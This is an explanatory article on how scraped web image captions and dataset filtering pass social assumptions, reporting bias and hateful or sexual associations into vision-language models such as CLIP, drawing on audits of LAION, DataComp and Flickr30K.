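# What values and norms enter vision-language models through scraped image captions

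## How web captions become training data

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that learns from images and text together. Some match pictures to phrases, some generate pictures from written requests, and others are chat models that accept photographs. Most learned to connect words with images from captions that developers gathered automatically from the web, hundreds of millions or billions at a time. People wrote those captions for other purposes, such as selling a lamp, getting a page into search results, or describing a picture to a blind reader. Nearly every step from web page to model discards some captions and keeps others. This selection partly determines which assumptions about people, harm and appropriateness the captions carry, and how much those assumptions affect the models' behaviour.

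### From a web page to an image-text pair

Most scraped captions are alt-text, which a web author can attach to an image through the "alt" attribute in a page's HTML. Screen readers read it aloud, and browsers show it when the image fails to load. WHATWG's *Living Standard* (2025), the HTML specification that browser makers follow, calls for text that could replace the image without changing the page's meaning. It advises against merely describing the image and rules out using the attribute for a caption. In one of its examples, a news item about a referendum has a photograph of a country's president. If the president's expression affects how readers will interpret the story, a suitable alt-text is "The President is sad." The paragraph beside the photograph explains that she has written an open letter to voters, and a reader who cannot see the image learns that the president is a woman only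 from the pronoun in that paragraph.

If a news site publishes this page, a copy will probably end up in Common Crawl, a public archive whose operators have crawled the web since 2008 and release a new snapshot roughly every month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, collected in two weeks. Dataset builders work from the smaller metadata files that come with each snapshot, which list, among other things, the image tags on every page. For *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched these files for images with alt-text and stored each image's address with the text. In the president's case, that leaves a photograph and four words, without the letter, the referendum or the pronoun.

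Some images drop out at this point because nobody wrote anything about them. WHATWG tells web authors to leave the alt attribute empty for decorative images, and allows the same for the president's photograph if it shows just a face. Many authors ignore the guidance. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those with alt-text had something useless, such as the word "blank". The paper adds that many authors write alt-text for search engines rather than people.

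The LAION pipeline then ran a language detector over the text, downloaded the images and applied crude filters that dropped any text shorter than five characters, any image file under five kilobytes, and suspicious or redundant files. The length rule keeps "The President is sad.", which has 21 characters, but drops the single letters "R", "G" and "B", which WHATWG gives as correct alt-text for the parts of a colour-mode button.

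The last filter removed the most data, about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. Schuhmann and colleagues used CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 image-text matching model, to score how well each text fitted its image, with a maximum score of 1. They discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. The president's photograph therefore enters the dataset only if CLIP scores it high enough against a sentence about a sad president.

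In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) give the most complete account of how a pool shrinks before any such quality filter. They extracted image addresses with non-empty alt-text from every Common Crawl snapshot between 2014 and 2022 and removed exact duplicates, which left about 88 billion pairs. They tried to download 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion, or 42%. Classifiers for unsafe text and explicit images removed about 19% of those, leaving 13.6 billion. The group removed another half billion whose images nearly duplicated pictures in their planned test sets. They then drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from the remaining 13.1 billion and blurred the faces.

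### The main datasets

OpenAI's dataset came first and set the pattern for the others. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) report that many "titles" in a collection of 100 million Flickr photographs were camera file names, and that only 15 million images had a usable English title or description. They therefore built their own set of 400 million image-text pairs from what they call a variety of publicly available sources, which they don't specify further. They looked for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries. The core of the query list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and they added common word pairs, the titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles and the entries of WordNet, a lexical database. No query could contribute more than 20,000 pairs. This cap flattens the web's own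 proportions, so OpenAI partly decided how often each subject appears in the dataset.

OpenAI released the trained model but not its training data. The open-data group LAION set out to fill the gap, starting with LAION-400M. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (*LAION-400M*, 2021) chose a stricter similarity threshold of 0.3 for this dataset after inspecting examples by eye. Google built a far larger private collection, WebLI, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (*PaLI*, 2022) document with a datasheet. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, 2025) later built a dataset ten times the size of WebLI.

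| Dataset | Size | Where the text comes from | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's WebImageText (2021) | 400 million pairs | Unnamed public web sources, matched to 500,000 queries | Never released |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 413 million pairs | Alt-text from Common Crawl | Image links, texts and CLIP embeddings released |
| LAION-5B (2022) | 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them English | Alt-text from Common Crawl | Image links, texts and tags released; taken down in December 2023 |
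| DataComp CommonPool (2023) | 12.8 billion pairs | Alt-text from Common Crawl, 2014–2022 | Image links and texts released under an open licence |
| DataComp-1B (2023) | 1.4 billion pairs | The filtered part of CommonPool | Released |
| WebLI (2022) | About 10 billion images, 12 billion alt-texts, 109 languages | Alt-text, page titles and text recognised inside images | Not distributed |
| WebLI-100B (2025) | 100 billion pairs | Alt-text and page titles | No public release |

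LAION and DataComp publish lists of links and texts without the pictures. Anyone training on them must download the images, and some will have disappeared. Hong and colleagues recount that LAION-5B went offline after a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it.

The builders also disagreed about what to do with offensive material. Schuhmann and colleagues tagged about 3% of LAION-5B's images as "not safe for work", chiefly for nudity and sex, and left them in so that others could study them. They recommended the dataset for academic research only. Gadre and colleagues deleted what their classifiers flagged. Google excluded images it identified as adult content. For Google's own training run, Chen and colleagues kept only the best-scoring tenth of WebLI's pairs. Nearly everything outsiders know about web captions comes from LAION and CommonPool, because they can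 open those datasets. It is reasonable to guess, but not established, that OpenAI's 400 million pairs are similar.

### What contrastive training does with a caption

A CLIP-type model consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list with the same number of entries. The program scales both lists to a vector length of one, so that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1.

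Radford and colleagues first tried to train a network to predict the exact words of each caption. This was slow, because the same picture can come with so many different texts. They switched to an easier task. Given a batch of N images and their N captions, the model has to work out which caption belongs to which image. Write s<sub>ij</sub> for the similarity between image i and caption j. The probability that the model assigns to caption j, given image i, is

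$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the model separates close scores. The training loss is the average of −log p<sub>ii</sub> over the batch, averaged again with the same quantity computed in the other direction, from captions to images. Training adjusts both networks to make the loss smaller.

In a batch of only three captions, the president's photograph might have a similarity of 0.30 with its true caption, "The President is sad.", 0.25 with "Woman at a desk" and 0.20 with "Green apple chair". Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives exponents of 30, 25 and 20. Relative to the true caption, the other two have weights of e<sup>−5</sup> ≈ 0.0067 and e<sup>−10</sup> ≈ 0.00005, so the true caption gets a probability of 1/1.0068, or about 99.3%. A gap of only 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, is enough to bring the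 probability close to 1. Radford and colleagues started at a temperature of 0.07 and let training lower it to no less than 0.01. At 0.07, the same similarities would give the true caption a probability of only 58%.

The formula contains pixels, words and the fact that a given image and text arrived together. It has no slot for a label saying that the photograph shows a woman, an office or a head of state. One can see what this means from the direction in which a training step pushes the image's vector. For the image-to-text half of the loss, that direction is

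$$v_i - \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_{ik}\, v_k$$

where v<sub>i</sub> is the vector of the image's own caption and the sum is the average of all captions in the batch, weighted by their current probabilities. The image moves towards its own caption and away from the others. Had the site written "Failed leader breaks down", the same pixels would have moved somewhere else. And since Radford and colleagues started both networks from random weights, no earlier human labelling stood behind the captions to correct them.

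Training also pushes each image away from the captions of other images. "Woman at a desk" may be true of a photograph, but the loss counts it as a mismatch if it came with another image. When a caption leaves out something visible, the model can therefore learn a little about which images the omitted words do not go with. A single case has almost no effect, but each batch of 32,768 pairs used to train CLIP contains more than a billion mismatched combinations. Over many batches, the model learns which words accompany which kinds of picture more often than other words do.

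Newer training methods rely somewhat less on captions. SigLIP, Google's successor to CLIP, replaces the competition among captions with a separate decision about whether each image and caption match. According to *SigLIP 2* (2025), the current version also learns to generate captions, and the last fifth of training adds tasks that use only the image, such as filling in masked regions. Some of the model's visual knowledge therefore doesn't come from captions, but it still learns from text which words go with which images.

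### Where CLIP-type models end up

Few people use a CLIP-type model directly. Its parts are reused in other systems, the image encoder most widely. A typical chat model passes a photograph through a pretrained encoder, converts the output into a form that resembles word tokens, and feeds it to a language model. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such systems from 70 encoders and three language models. They point out that the encoder determines which visual information the language model receives.

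Published sources identify the encoder for some models. Google's Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP encoder with 400 million parameters, and *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) notes that the encoder's weights stayed frozen while the language model trained. Wang and colleagues name WebLI as a training source for SigLIP, so Gemma 3 can be traced back to alt-text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that Alibaba trained itself, with a "CLIP pretraining stage". Kimi-2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also builds on SigLIP, according to a secondary account in *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026).

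Less information is public about other models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the sizes of its vision encoders, 150 and 550 million parameters. NVIDIA's model page for the 31-billion-parameter version describes the training data only as web documents, code, images and audio, and lists the labelling method as undisclosed. There seems to be no comparable public description of the image encoders in current GPT, Claude and Gemini models. It is unknown whether they descend from contrastive training on alt-text, though it would be unsurprising if they did.

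*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) identifies Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open models to take in text, sound and raw image patches without a separate encoder. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) measured what models lose without one. In their small test models, seeing the document raised accuracy on the digits in answers from 62% to 90% with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, but by only two or three points without an encoder. A copy of the encoder with random weights did not help in the training time they gave it, so the benefit came from what the encoder had already learned. They tested reading and layout, so their results don't show whether an encoder passes on social associations as readily. Models without an encoder can still learn from captions. Ge and colleagues trained theirs partly on 15 million web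 captions, which the models had to predict word by word.

Image generators such as the original Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, use CLIP's text encoder to turn a user's prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion's developers also trained it on LAION's web images and captions, which CLIP had already filtered, including a subset of images that a scoring program built on CLIP had rated as attractive. The 400 million unreleased image-caption pairs that OpenAI used to train CLIP could therefore influence the generator through the text encoder, the filtering or the scoring, and someone who sees only the finished picture can't easily tell which.

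The third use is filtering the next dataset. LAION-400M, LAION-5B and DataComp-1B all consist of pairs selected by a CLIP model, and new CLIP-type models were then trained on them. Hong and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation puts any deployed use of CLIP out of scope, but that datasets filtered with CLIP have been used in products with tens of millions of users. They also find that this filtering removes data about some groups of people more often than others.

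### Frequency, convention and evaluation

It is hard to say what it means for values to enter a model through its captions, because a caption can contribute at least three different things, and they are norms in different senses.

One thing a model learns from captions is how often certain people appear with certain words. If most photographs captioned "president" show men, the vector for that word will lie closer to pictures of men. This is a norm only in the statistical sense of what is usual, unless a system treats the usual case as the default, for instance by drawing a man whenever a prompt contains "president". These frequencies may or may not match the world, and they can differ between a dataset's images and its text. Chen and colleagues ran an automatic tool over 112,782 examples from WebLI. It classed 54% of the people in the images as feminine-presenting and 46% as masculine-presenting.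 In the texts, however, 38% of pronouns were male and 30% were female, and most of the rest were "they" or "them". The sample is a tiny part of WebLI, and a pronoun need not refer to the person pictured, but the difference is a reason to count both pictures and words.

What a caption mentions depends on a social norm, a rule that writers follow and readers expect, usually without anyone stating it. WHATWG does state one such rule for a news photograph that shows only a politician's face. It says that hair colour, skin colour and the number of eyes are of no interest to the reader, but that a sad or happy expression may be worth a sentence. For a photograph in a biography of Isaac Asimov, however, the same document recommends mentioning his dark hair, tall forehead and glasses. Both pieces of advice are sensible for their page. The scraping pipeline discards the page, so a model learns from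 both captions without the context that explains why they describe different things.

Captions also evaluate people, calling them attractive, criminal or obscene. These are values in the everyday sense, because the writer is approving, condemning or saying what decent people should not be shown. Attractiveness is a matter of taste, being a criminal is a legal status that an image cannot establish, and obscenity depends on what a community tolerates. In contrastive training, the model learns which images each of these words goes with, exactly as it does for "wooden", and the data no longer shows who made the judgement.

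The categories overlap. A site that writes "female president" but would never write "male president" follows a convention that reflects an expectation that presidents are usually men. Still, the distinction matters for diagnosis. Suppose a model places photographs of young men from one ethnic group unusually close to the word "criminal". News sites may have published more arrest photographs of them. Or the sites may have published similar numbers for every group, but mentioned the charge in some captions and the man's job in others. Or writers may have used the word as an insult for people who had not been charged with anything. The similarity score would look the same in all three cases, so one would have to check the captions to find the cause.

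## What caption writers mention and leave out

Caption writers on the web have different purposes, which affect the words they use for the people in the pictures. Explaining why a model associates a word with a group of people therefore requires knowing who wrote the captions and for whom.

### Who writes captions, and for whom

Many captions come from shops. *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's early 2024 investigation of LAION-5B, counts about 140 million pairs from Shopify, which hosts online shops, 155 million from Pinterest and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations. Together, these sites supplied about 6% of the dataset. One shop's caption, "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear", gives the product and brand but would leave out a model wearing the sunglasses. Shopify's sellers often choose words that customers might type, to improve their Google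 ranking. Pinterest shows the alt-text as a visible caption, and its users learned to write it before posting. SlidePlayer seems to fill in the alt-text automatically with the words on the slide.

Other captions do describe people. For *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) searched LAION for the names of occupations. One caption they found begins "Portrait of smiling young female mechanic" and reads like a stock photo agency's. The woman is anonymous, so the seller lists what a picture editor might search for, such as her age, sex, mood, job and surroundings. Another begins "BCCI president N Srinivasan" and reads like a news agency's. It gives the man's name and office because readers want to know who he is, and it doesn't mention his sex or looks. Whether a caption says that someone is a woman therefore depends partly on whether the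 writer knows her name.

Alt-text exists to describe images to blind readers, but descriptions written for them are harder to find. The literature review in *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) cites surveys in which the share of images with a description on large commercial and news sites rose from about 40% in 2006 to 72% in 2018. On Twitter in 2019, the share was 0.1%. A scraper that needs alt-text will therefore collect far more from organisations than from people posting their own photographs. Mähr and Twente write in *Seeing History Unseen* that even in digital archives, authors or curators typically write alt-text last, if at all. They had four chat models draft alt-text from historical images and their catalogue records, and found that the drafts sometimes repeated harmful terms from the historical material.

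Buschek and Thorp conclude that LAION-5B holds less about how humans see the world than about how search engines see it. This fairly describes the incentives on a site like Shopify, but they didn't sort the captions by purpose, and about 94% of the pairs come from sites other than the three they single out. A seller who writes for a search engine is also guessing what people will look for, so the caption still reflects human expectations.

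### Leaving out the obvious

Caption writers leave out most of what a picture shows, whatever their purpose. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that "at the game today!" is a more likely caption than one that counts 37 people standing behind a field. They explain this with the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to say as much as the occasion requires and no more, to have grounds for what they say, and to be relevant and clear. To write "six cats" instead of "a group of cats", the writer has to count them, and readers rarely want to know the number. Writing "there are no parrots" under a picture of a dog and a cat would make parrots seem important.

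Reporting bias is the gap between how often something is true of an image and how often a caption mentions it. In an early study, *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) note that people call a yellow scooter yellow but leave the colour out when they describe bananas. They compared captions with object labels for 73 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of photographs captioned by paid crowdworkers and labelled separately by other workers. Caption writers mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared, and for many kinds the unmentioned objects were mostly small or medium-sized.

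Misra and colleagues then split the probability that a caption contains a word into two questions, whether the thing is there and whether it is worth saying:

$$P(\text{mentioned}) = P(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{present})\,P(\text{present}) + P(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{absent})\,P(\text{absent})$$

"Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias" trained a network, using only captions as labels, to estimate separately whether an object is in an image and whether a person would mention it. The separation raised the network's score for recognising 73 kinds of object, tested against object labels, from 63.7 to 66.8 (mean average precision, out of 100). This modest gain suggests that omissions follow a pattern that a program can partly learn from the picture. CLIP's contrastive training doesn't separate the two estimates, so a missing word counts the same whether the object was absent or too ordinary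 to mention.

### Who goes without an adjective

Just as caption writers leave out what is typical of bananas, they leave out what they take to be typical of people, or of people in a given role. Linguists call "surgeon" the "unmarked" form and "female surgeon" the "marked" form. "Female surgeon" and "male nurse" suggest that the writer or the intended reader expects a surgeon to be a man and a nurse to be a woman.

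Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, examined how often caption writers mention a baby's race or skin colour. The dataset contains some 30,000 photographs with five crowdsourced descriptions each. He sorted the 697 pictures whose descriptions contain the word "baby" by eye and found 504 with white babies, 66 with Asian babies and 36 with black babies. At least one writer mentioned race or skin colour for five of the white babies (about 1%), three of the Asian babies (about 5%) and four of the black babies (about 11%). These numbers are very small, and in the Asian group the mention sometimes referred to the mother.

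A larger comparison by Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, supports the pattern. It covered 1,014 of the same photographs, with 5,070 descriptions each in English, German and Dutch. German and Dutch writers called someone white only to distinguish them from someone of another ethnicity in the same picture. The English descriptions contained just five exceptions. Writers in all three languages often used words such as "black", "dark-skinned" or "Asian" for other people. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that writers in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands treat white as the default because white people are the majority there. They add that "blonde" and "brunette" can indirectly mark someone as white.

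If that explanation is right, the default should change with the writer, and two anecdotes that van Miltenburg and colleagues take from earlier work suggest that it does. English-speaking annotators called a woman with a camera "Asian", while Chinese annotators called her "middle-aged". Japanese crowdworkers who described COCO's mostly European and American pictures used "foreign" and "overseas" so often that the researchers changed the instructions to forbid those words. Writers' familiarity with a place also affects what they mention. Three of the five Dutch writers who described a photograph taken in the Tuileries Garden in Paris named the place or a landmark in it. None of the German or American writers identified it correctly, and they wrote about the chair, the pond and the man's white sweatshirt instead.

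English heavily influences what web captions treat as ordinary. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, estimate that it accounts for about a third of raw image-text pairs. They translated the captions of 128 million web pairs into English and found that captions translated from other languages still differed from those originally in English. The images differed too (a stove looks different from one country to another), so this isn't a comparison of descriptions of the same picture. By Buschek and Thorp's count, LAION-5B has 1.6 English captions for every English speaker and one Swahili caption for every 35 Swahili speakers. The language labels are rough, though. Most of the 34 million captions labeled Luxembourgish appear to be in English or some other language.

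A marked word is weak evidence about the person who wrote it. Van Miltenburg observes that someone who writes "a girls basketball game" may just be giving a helpful detail. Crowdworkers also have to write something about every picture, and may mention skin colour because they have little else to say. Negations are stronger evidence. A writer who says that a boy is eating pie "without utensils" evidently thinks that people should eat pie with utensils. Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016), in *Pragmatic factors in image description*, sorted such negations in Flickr30K into categories by hand. Negations are rare, with 27 in the 5,070 English descriptions of the three-language comparison, 20 in the German and 11 in the Dutch. Only one picture, of a man with two prosthetic legs, drew a negation in all three languages. The writers described him as having no legs, mentioning his disability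 as a departure from the body they expected and leaving out the visible prostheses.

Writers also add details that the picture cannot show. One Flickr30K photograph shows a blond woman and a bald man with crossed arms standing indoors and looking at each other. Only one of its five descriptions says roughly that. Three others describe one of them as the other's boss, and in two of these the woman is the subordinate. One also calls her "hot". Van Miltenburg found similar guesses about ethnicity, family ties, occupations, events, activities and motives. Writers called dark-skinned people African-American regardless of where the picture was taken. In the German descriptions, one worker described two KLM stewards in trouser suits as lesbians.

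### One hundred doctors

When captions mention gender more often for one group than another, word counts can misrepresent who is in the photographs. In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs of doctors, 70 show men and 30 show women. The captions say "female" for 12 of the women and "male" for two of the men, and the other 86 have no gender word. "Female" therefore appears six times as often as "male", even though most of the doctors are men.

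| | Men | Women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Captions with a gender word | 2 | 12 | 14% |
| Captions without one | 68 | 18 | 79% |

The pictures in the collection are 70% men, but the captions contain "female doctor" six times as often as "male doctor", so someone who searches only the text might conclude that women dominate the data. When a caption uses "doctor" without mentioning gender, the pictures are 79% men.

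If writers state the gender of a share *m* of the men and a share *f* of the women, then among the remaining captions

$$\frac{\text{men}}{\text{women}} = \frac{\text{men in all photographs}}{\text{women in all photographs}} \times \frac{1-m}{1-f}$$

In the example, *m* is 2/70, or about 3%, and *f* is 12/30, or 40%, so the last factor is about 1.6. This factor doesn't depend on the share of women in the photographs. If there were 50 men and 50 women, and writers mentioned gender at the same rates as before, about 62% of the captions without a gender word would still describe men. Adding pictures of women until the numbers were equal would therefore not balance the plain word unless the writers also changed how they described women.

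LAION shows the same pattern. Seshadri and colleagues sampled 500 captions for each of 62 occupations and used CLIP to classify the people in the images as male or female, keeping only images with a single face and a confident result. Captions mentioned the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. At those rates, removing captions with gender words roughly doubles the ratio of men to women among mechanics. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions had a gender word and 10% of those whose captions had none. Across occupations, the more women the images showed, the less often captions mentioned that someone was female (a correlation of −0.46). CLIP learned what men and women look like from web captions, so its labels are not independent evidence, but its errors would have to be large and lopsided to produce gaps of this size.

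### Should a description mention race, gender or disability?

People who write alt-text for blind readers have to decide deliberately what to mention, and they disagree. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) compared the rules that Facebook and two museums had at the time for describing people. Unlike the museums, Facebook does not publish its guidelines, so the researchers pieced them together from a company research paper, blog posts and press coverage. Facebook had introduced automatic alt-text in 2016. To decide what the system could mention, the company asked people to pick out the prominent things in a sample of photographs, took the 200 most common concepts and removed 103 of them. It removed words for gender because it considered gender more personal and complex than what a photograph shows. It also removed "young" and "happy" as too dependent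 on context, but kept "beard" and "jewelry".

The Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York starts from the principle that blind visitors should be told whatever sighted visitors can see. Its guidelines allow writers to mention a person's gender if the person clearly performs it or someone can verify it. The Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago uses "person" by default and names a gender only if it is both evident and verifiable. Both museums prefer describing skin tone to using ethnic labels unless the writer knows the person's ethnicity.

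Hanley and colleagues separate three difficulties that such policies tend to treat as one. A program or a person may get the description wrong. The category may be one that no photograph can establish, such as gender or ethnicity. Or the description may be accurate and visible but irrelevant. A wheelchair is easy to recognise, and mentioning it may be essential for one picture, but for another it can draw attention to a disability that has nothing to do with the image.

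Describing only visible details doesn't fully avoid the problem. If a description says only "person" and "red nail polish", readers will probably assume the person is a woman. Which details count as visible also depends on social distinctions. Hanley and colleagues suggest that a very homogeneous society might have no reason to mention skin tone or eye shape.

Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who are also people of colour, non-binary or transgender, to hear from people who both read descriptions and are described by others. As readers, 19 said that appearance mattered when identity was the subject of a conversation, and 13 wanted it described so that they could judge whom they were talking to. They said much less when describing themselves. Of the 22 who posted photographs at least monthly, only three regularly mentioned their own race, gender and disabilities, and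 not in every picture. Most of the others assumed that their friends already knew. Seventeen did mention white canes, guide dogs and similar aids.

When asked how a stranger should describe them, 24 of the 25 participants preferred concrete details such as skin tone, hair and clothes to identity labels. They had reason to be wary, since 19 knew of times when others had misdescribed them. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants said this had affected them particularly badly, compared with four of the 17 people of colour. But some transgender and non-binary participants wanted descriptions to state their gender, correctly, as an affirmation. Others found "medium skin tone" close to meaningless, or feared that terms like "light" and "dark" would feed prejudice about shades of skin. Two argued that if a sighted writer has already made an assumption about someone, leaving it out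 only keeps it from the blind reader. Several worried that a description in every caption would make race or gender more prominent than it is to someone glancing at the picture.

A few participants described themselves because listeners otherwise assume that a person is white, cisgender and not disabled. The unmarked default thus affects readers as well as writers. The rule that alt-text should mention such traits when they matter has a problem, because each writer decides when they matter. The Flickr30K descriptions suggest that writers will find skin colour worth mentioning more often for black people than for white people. Writers could avoid this asymmetry by mentioning skin tone for everyone, as nearly all of Cooper Hewitt's examples do, or for no one, which is how Facebook handled gender. In the doctors' equation, either policy makes *m* and *f* equal and the last factor 1. But mentioning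 skin tone for everyone risks the overemphasis that some blind readers object to, and never mentioning it withholds what many of them want to know.

### From examples to counts

Little of this evidence shows how common a habit is among billions of web captions. The Flickr30K writers were paid to describe each picture in one sentence, which people filling in product pages almost never do. Instructions alone can change what captions mention a good deal. When Kamath and colleagues collected new captions for the same COCO photographs, instructions modelled on those used for two newer datasets produced two to three times as many captions with counts or spatial relations as COCO's own instructions did.

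Keyword searches can help show what captions in a web dataset mention, but the hits need checking against the images. In the English part of LAION-5B, Kamath and colleagues found number words and other signs of counting in 8.8% of captions. After reading 100 of these captions beside their images, they estimated that only 1.7% of all captions counted something visible. In COCO, the same check lowered the figure only from 10.8% to 10.4%. Words about people may be just as unreliable on the web, and captions often don't mention race or gender at all. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) makes this argument for labelling the people in the images as well. Later audits used such labels to measure links between groups and words.

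A reader also can't tell from the captions what a model will learn. In the example of the hundred doctors, a model might learn to connect women with medicine from the 12 captions with "female doctor", since that phrase is six times as common as "male doctor", but it could also learn from the 86 plain captions that a doctor is a man. Which of these happens, and for which prompts, depends on the training, so researchers have to test the model to find out.

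## Hateful and sexual language in caption datasets

The caption "female surgeon" mildly reflects its writer's assumptions. LAION's datasets also contain captions that insult people, threaten them or advertise them as pornography. Researchers began to measure such captions in 2021, soon after LAION-400M came out. Their counts are useful but depend a good deal on what the counting program classifies as hate.

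### Searching for ordinary words

LAION released LAION-400M with a search page that used CLIP to find the images whose vectors lay closest to the vector of a typed query. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) report that in September 2021 the page returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites for words with no sexual meaning. The queries included "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina", "black woman", "aunty", "mummy", the Spanish "abuela" (grandmother), and even "big" and "small". Some of the images showed rape, and others were doctored pictures of female celebrities.

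These searches show that the images are in the dataset and that a search tool built on it will return them to people who didn't ask for them, but not how common the images are. LAION put the share of "not safe for work" images below 1%, but 1% of 414 million is about 4 million pictures, enough to fill the first page of results for almost any query. The searches also reveal little about the captions. CLIP may have learned to associate "Latina" with pornography from OpenAI's unreleased data. If so, it would rank such pictures first even if no caption in LAION-400M contained the word.

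Birhane and colleagues anticipated this objection and searched the text itself. They took every caption containing "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "Nun" or "Latina" and checked whether the caption or the image's web address also contained one of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot".

| Word | Captions with the word | Also with one of the seven terms | Of these, image tagged "unlikely" to be NSFW | Of these, image tagged "NSFW" |
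|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 9,327 | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 1,623 | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 4,013 | 918 |

The connection on the search page therefore also appears in the captions. The percentages are rough, however, because "hot" and "adult" have many innocent uses, and if the program matched parts of words, it would also have counted the "hot" in every "photo". There is also no figure for a comparison word, such as "French" or "woman", to show how unusual 28% is. Still, even if half of the hits for "Latina" were mistakes, about one in seven captions with that word would be sexual.

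A likely reason that the word "Latina" is associated with sex in the dataset is that pornographic sites sort their pictures by ethnicity and caption them with the terms their customers search for. Someone who posts a photograph of her Latina grandmother has little reason to use the word. If so, the association is with the word, and most pictures of Latina women in the dataset may not be sexual.

The last two columns show LAION's own tags, which a CLIP-based program assigned from the image alone. For "Desi", it rated 79% of the suspicious pairs as unlikely to be NSFW. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the tags are unreliable. Some of these pairs may be keyword mistakes, but the researchers also found many harmless images with offensive captions. Such pairs could do more damage in contrastive training than openly pornographic ones, because a model learns to associate ordinary portraits with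 explicit words, rather than just learning what explicit pictures look like.

### The hate content rate

Two years later, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examined whether bigger datasets contain proportionally more hateful text. The researchers drew 100,000 captions from each of the 32 files of LAION-400M and each of the 128 files of LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, for totals of 3.2 million and 12.8 million. They ran the captions through pysentimiento, an open-source text-analysis library. Its hate-speech model gives each text three scores between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be hateful, to have a specific target and to be aggressive.

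Their measure, the hate content rate, is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold τ:

$$\text{HCR}(\tau) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,p_i > \tau\,]$$

N is the number of captions, p<sub>i</sub> is the score of caption i, and the bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. For the main comparison, p<sub>i</sub> is the highest of the three scores and τ is 0.5.

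Flagged captions made up 0.298% of LAION-400M and 0.344% of LAION-2B-en. The paper gives the same figures for the hateful score alone, so either that score accounts for nearly all the flags or the paper mislabeled one set of figures. Luccioni and Viviano's estimate for Common Crawl, which Birhane and colleagues cited in 2021, was much higher, at 4% to 5%, but a web page has many more words than a caption.

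The paper's headline result is that hate content rose by "nearly 12%". Birhane and colleagues used a deliberately cautious measure, the increase from the top of the smaller dataset's 95% confidence interval (0.292 to 0.304) to the bottom of the larger dataset's (0.341 to 0.347). The point estimates differ by about 15%. In absolute terms, the change is small, about 46 extra flagged captions per 100,000.

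Chance is implausible as an explanation for the difference with samples this large. Rates in individual files ranged from 0.26% to 0.33% in LAION-400M and from 0.297% to 0.382% in LAION-2B-en. These ranges overlap somewhat, but the averages are far apart relative to the spread. LAION-2B-en, the larger dataset, also had the higher rate at every threshold.

### Did scale cause the increase?

Size alone can't raise a percentage, since a random tenth of LAION-2B-en would have about the same rate as the whole, so the additional pairs must differ in some way. One known difference is that LAION used a looser CLIP threshold for the second dataset, 0.28 instead of 0.30. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation, and also guess that LAION's scraper drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl. They compared only two datasets, which differ in both size and how they were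 built, so they can't separate these causes.

*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of the same audit, says that LAION's files list a similarity score for every pair, so a partial test would be easy. Someone could drop the pairs below 0.30 from the larger sample and recalculate the rate. If it fell to about 0.298%, the looser threshold would be the likely cause of the higher rate. Even then, the warning about scale might hold in practice, because builders who want more pairs from the same web will often have to accept worse ones, though they could choose which ones.

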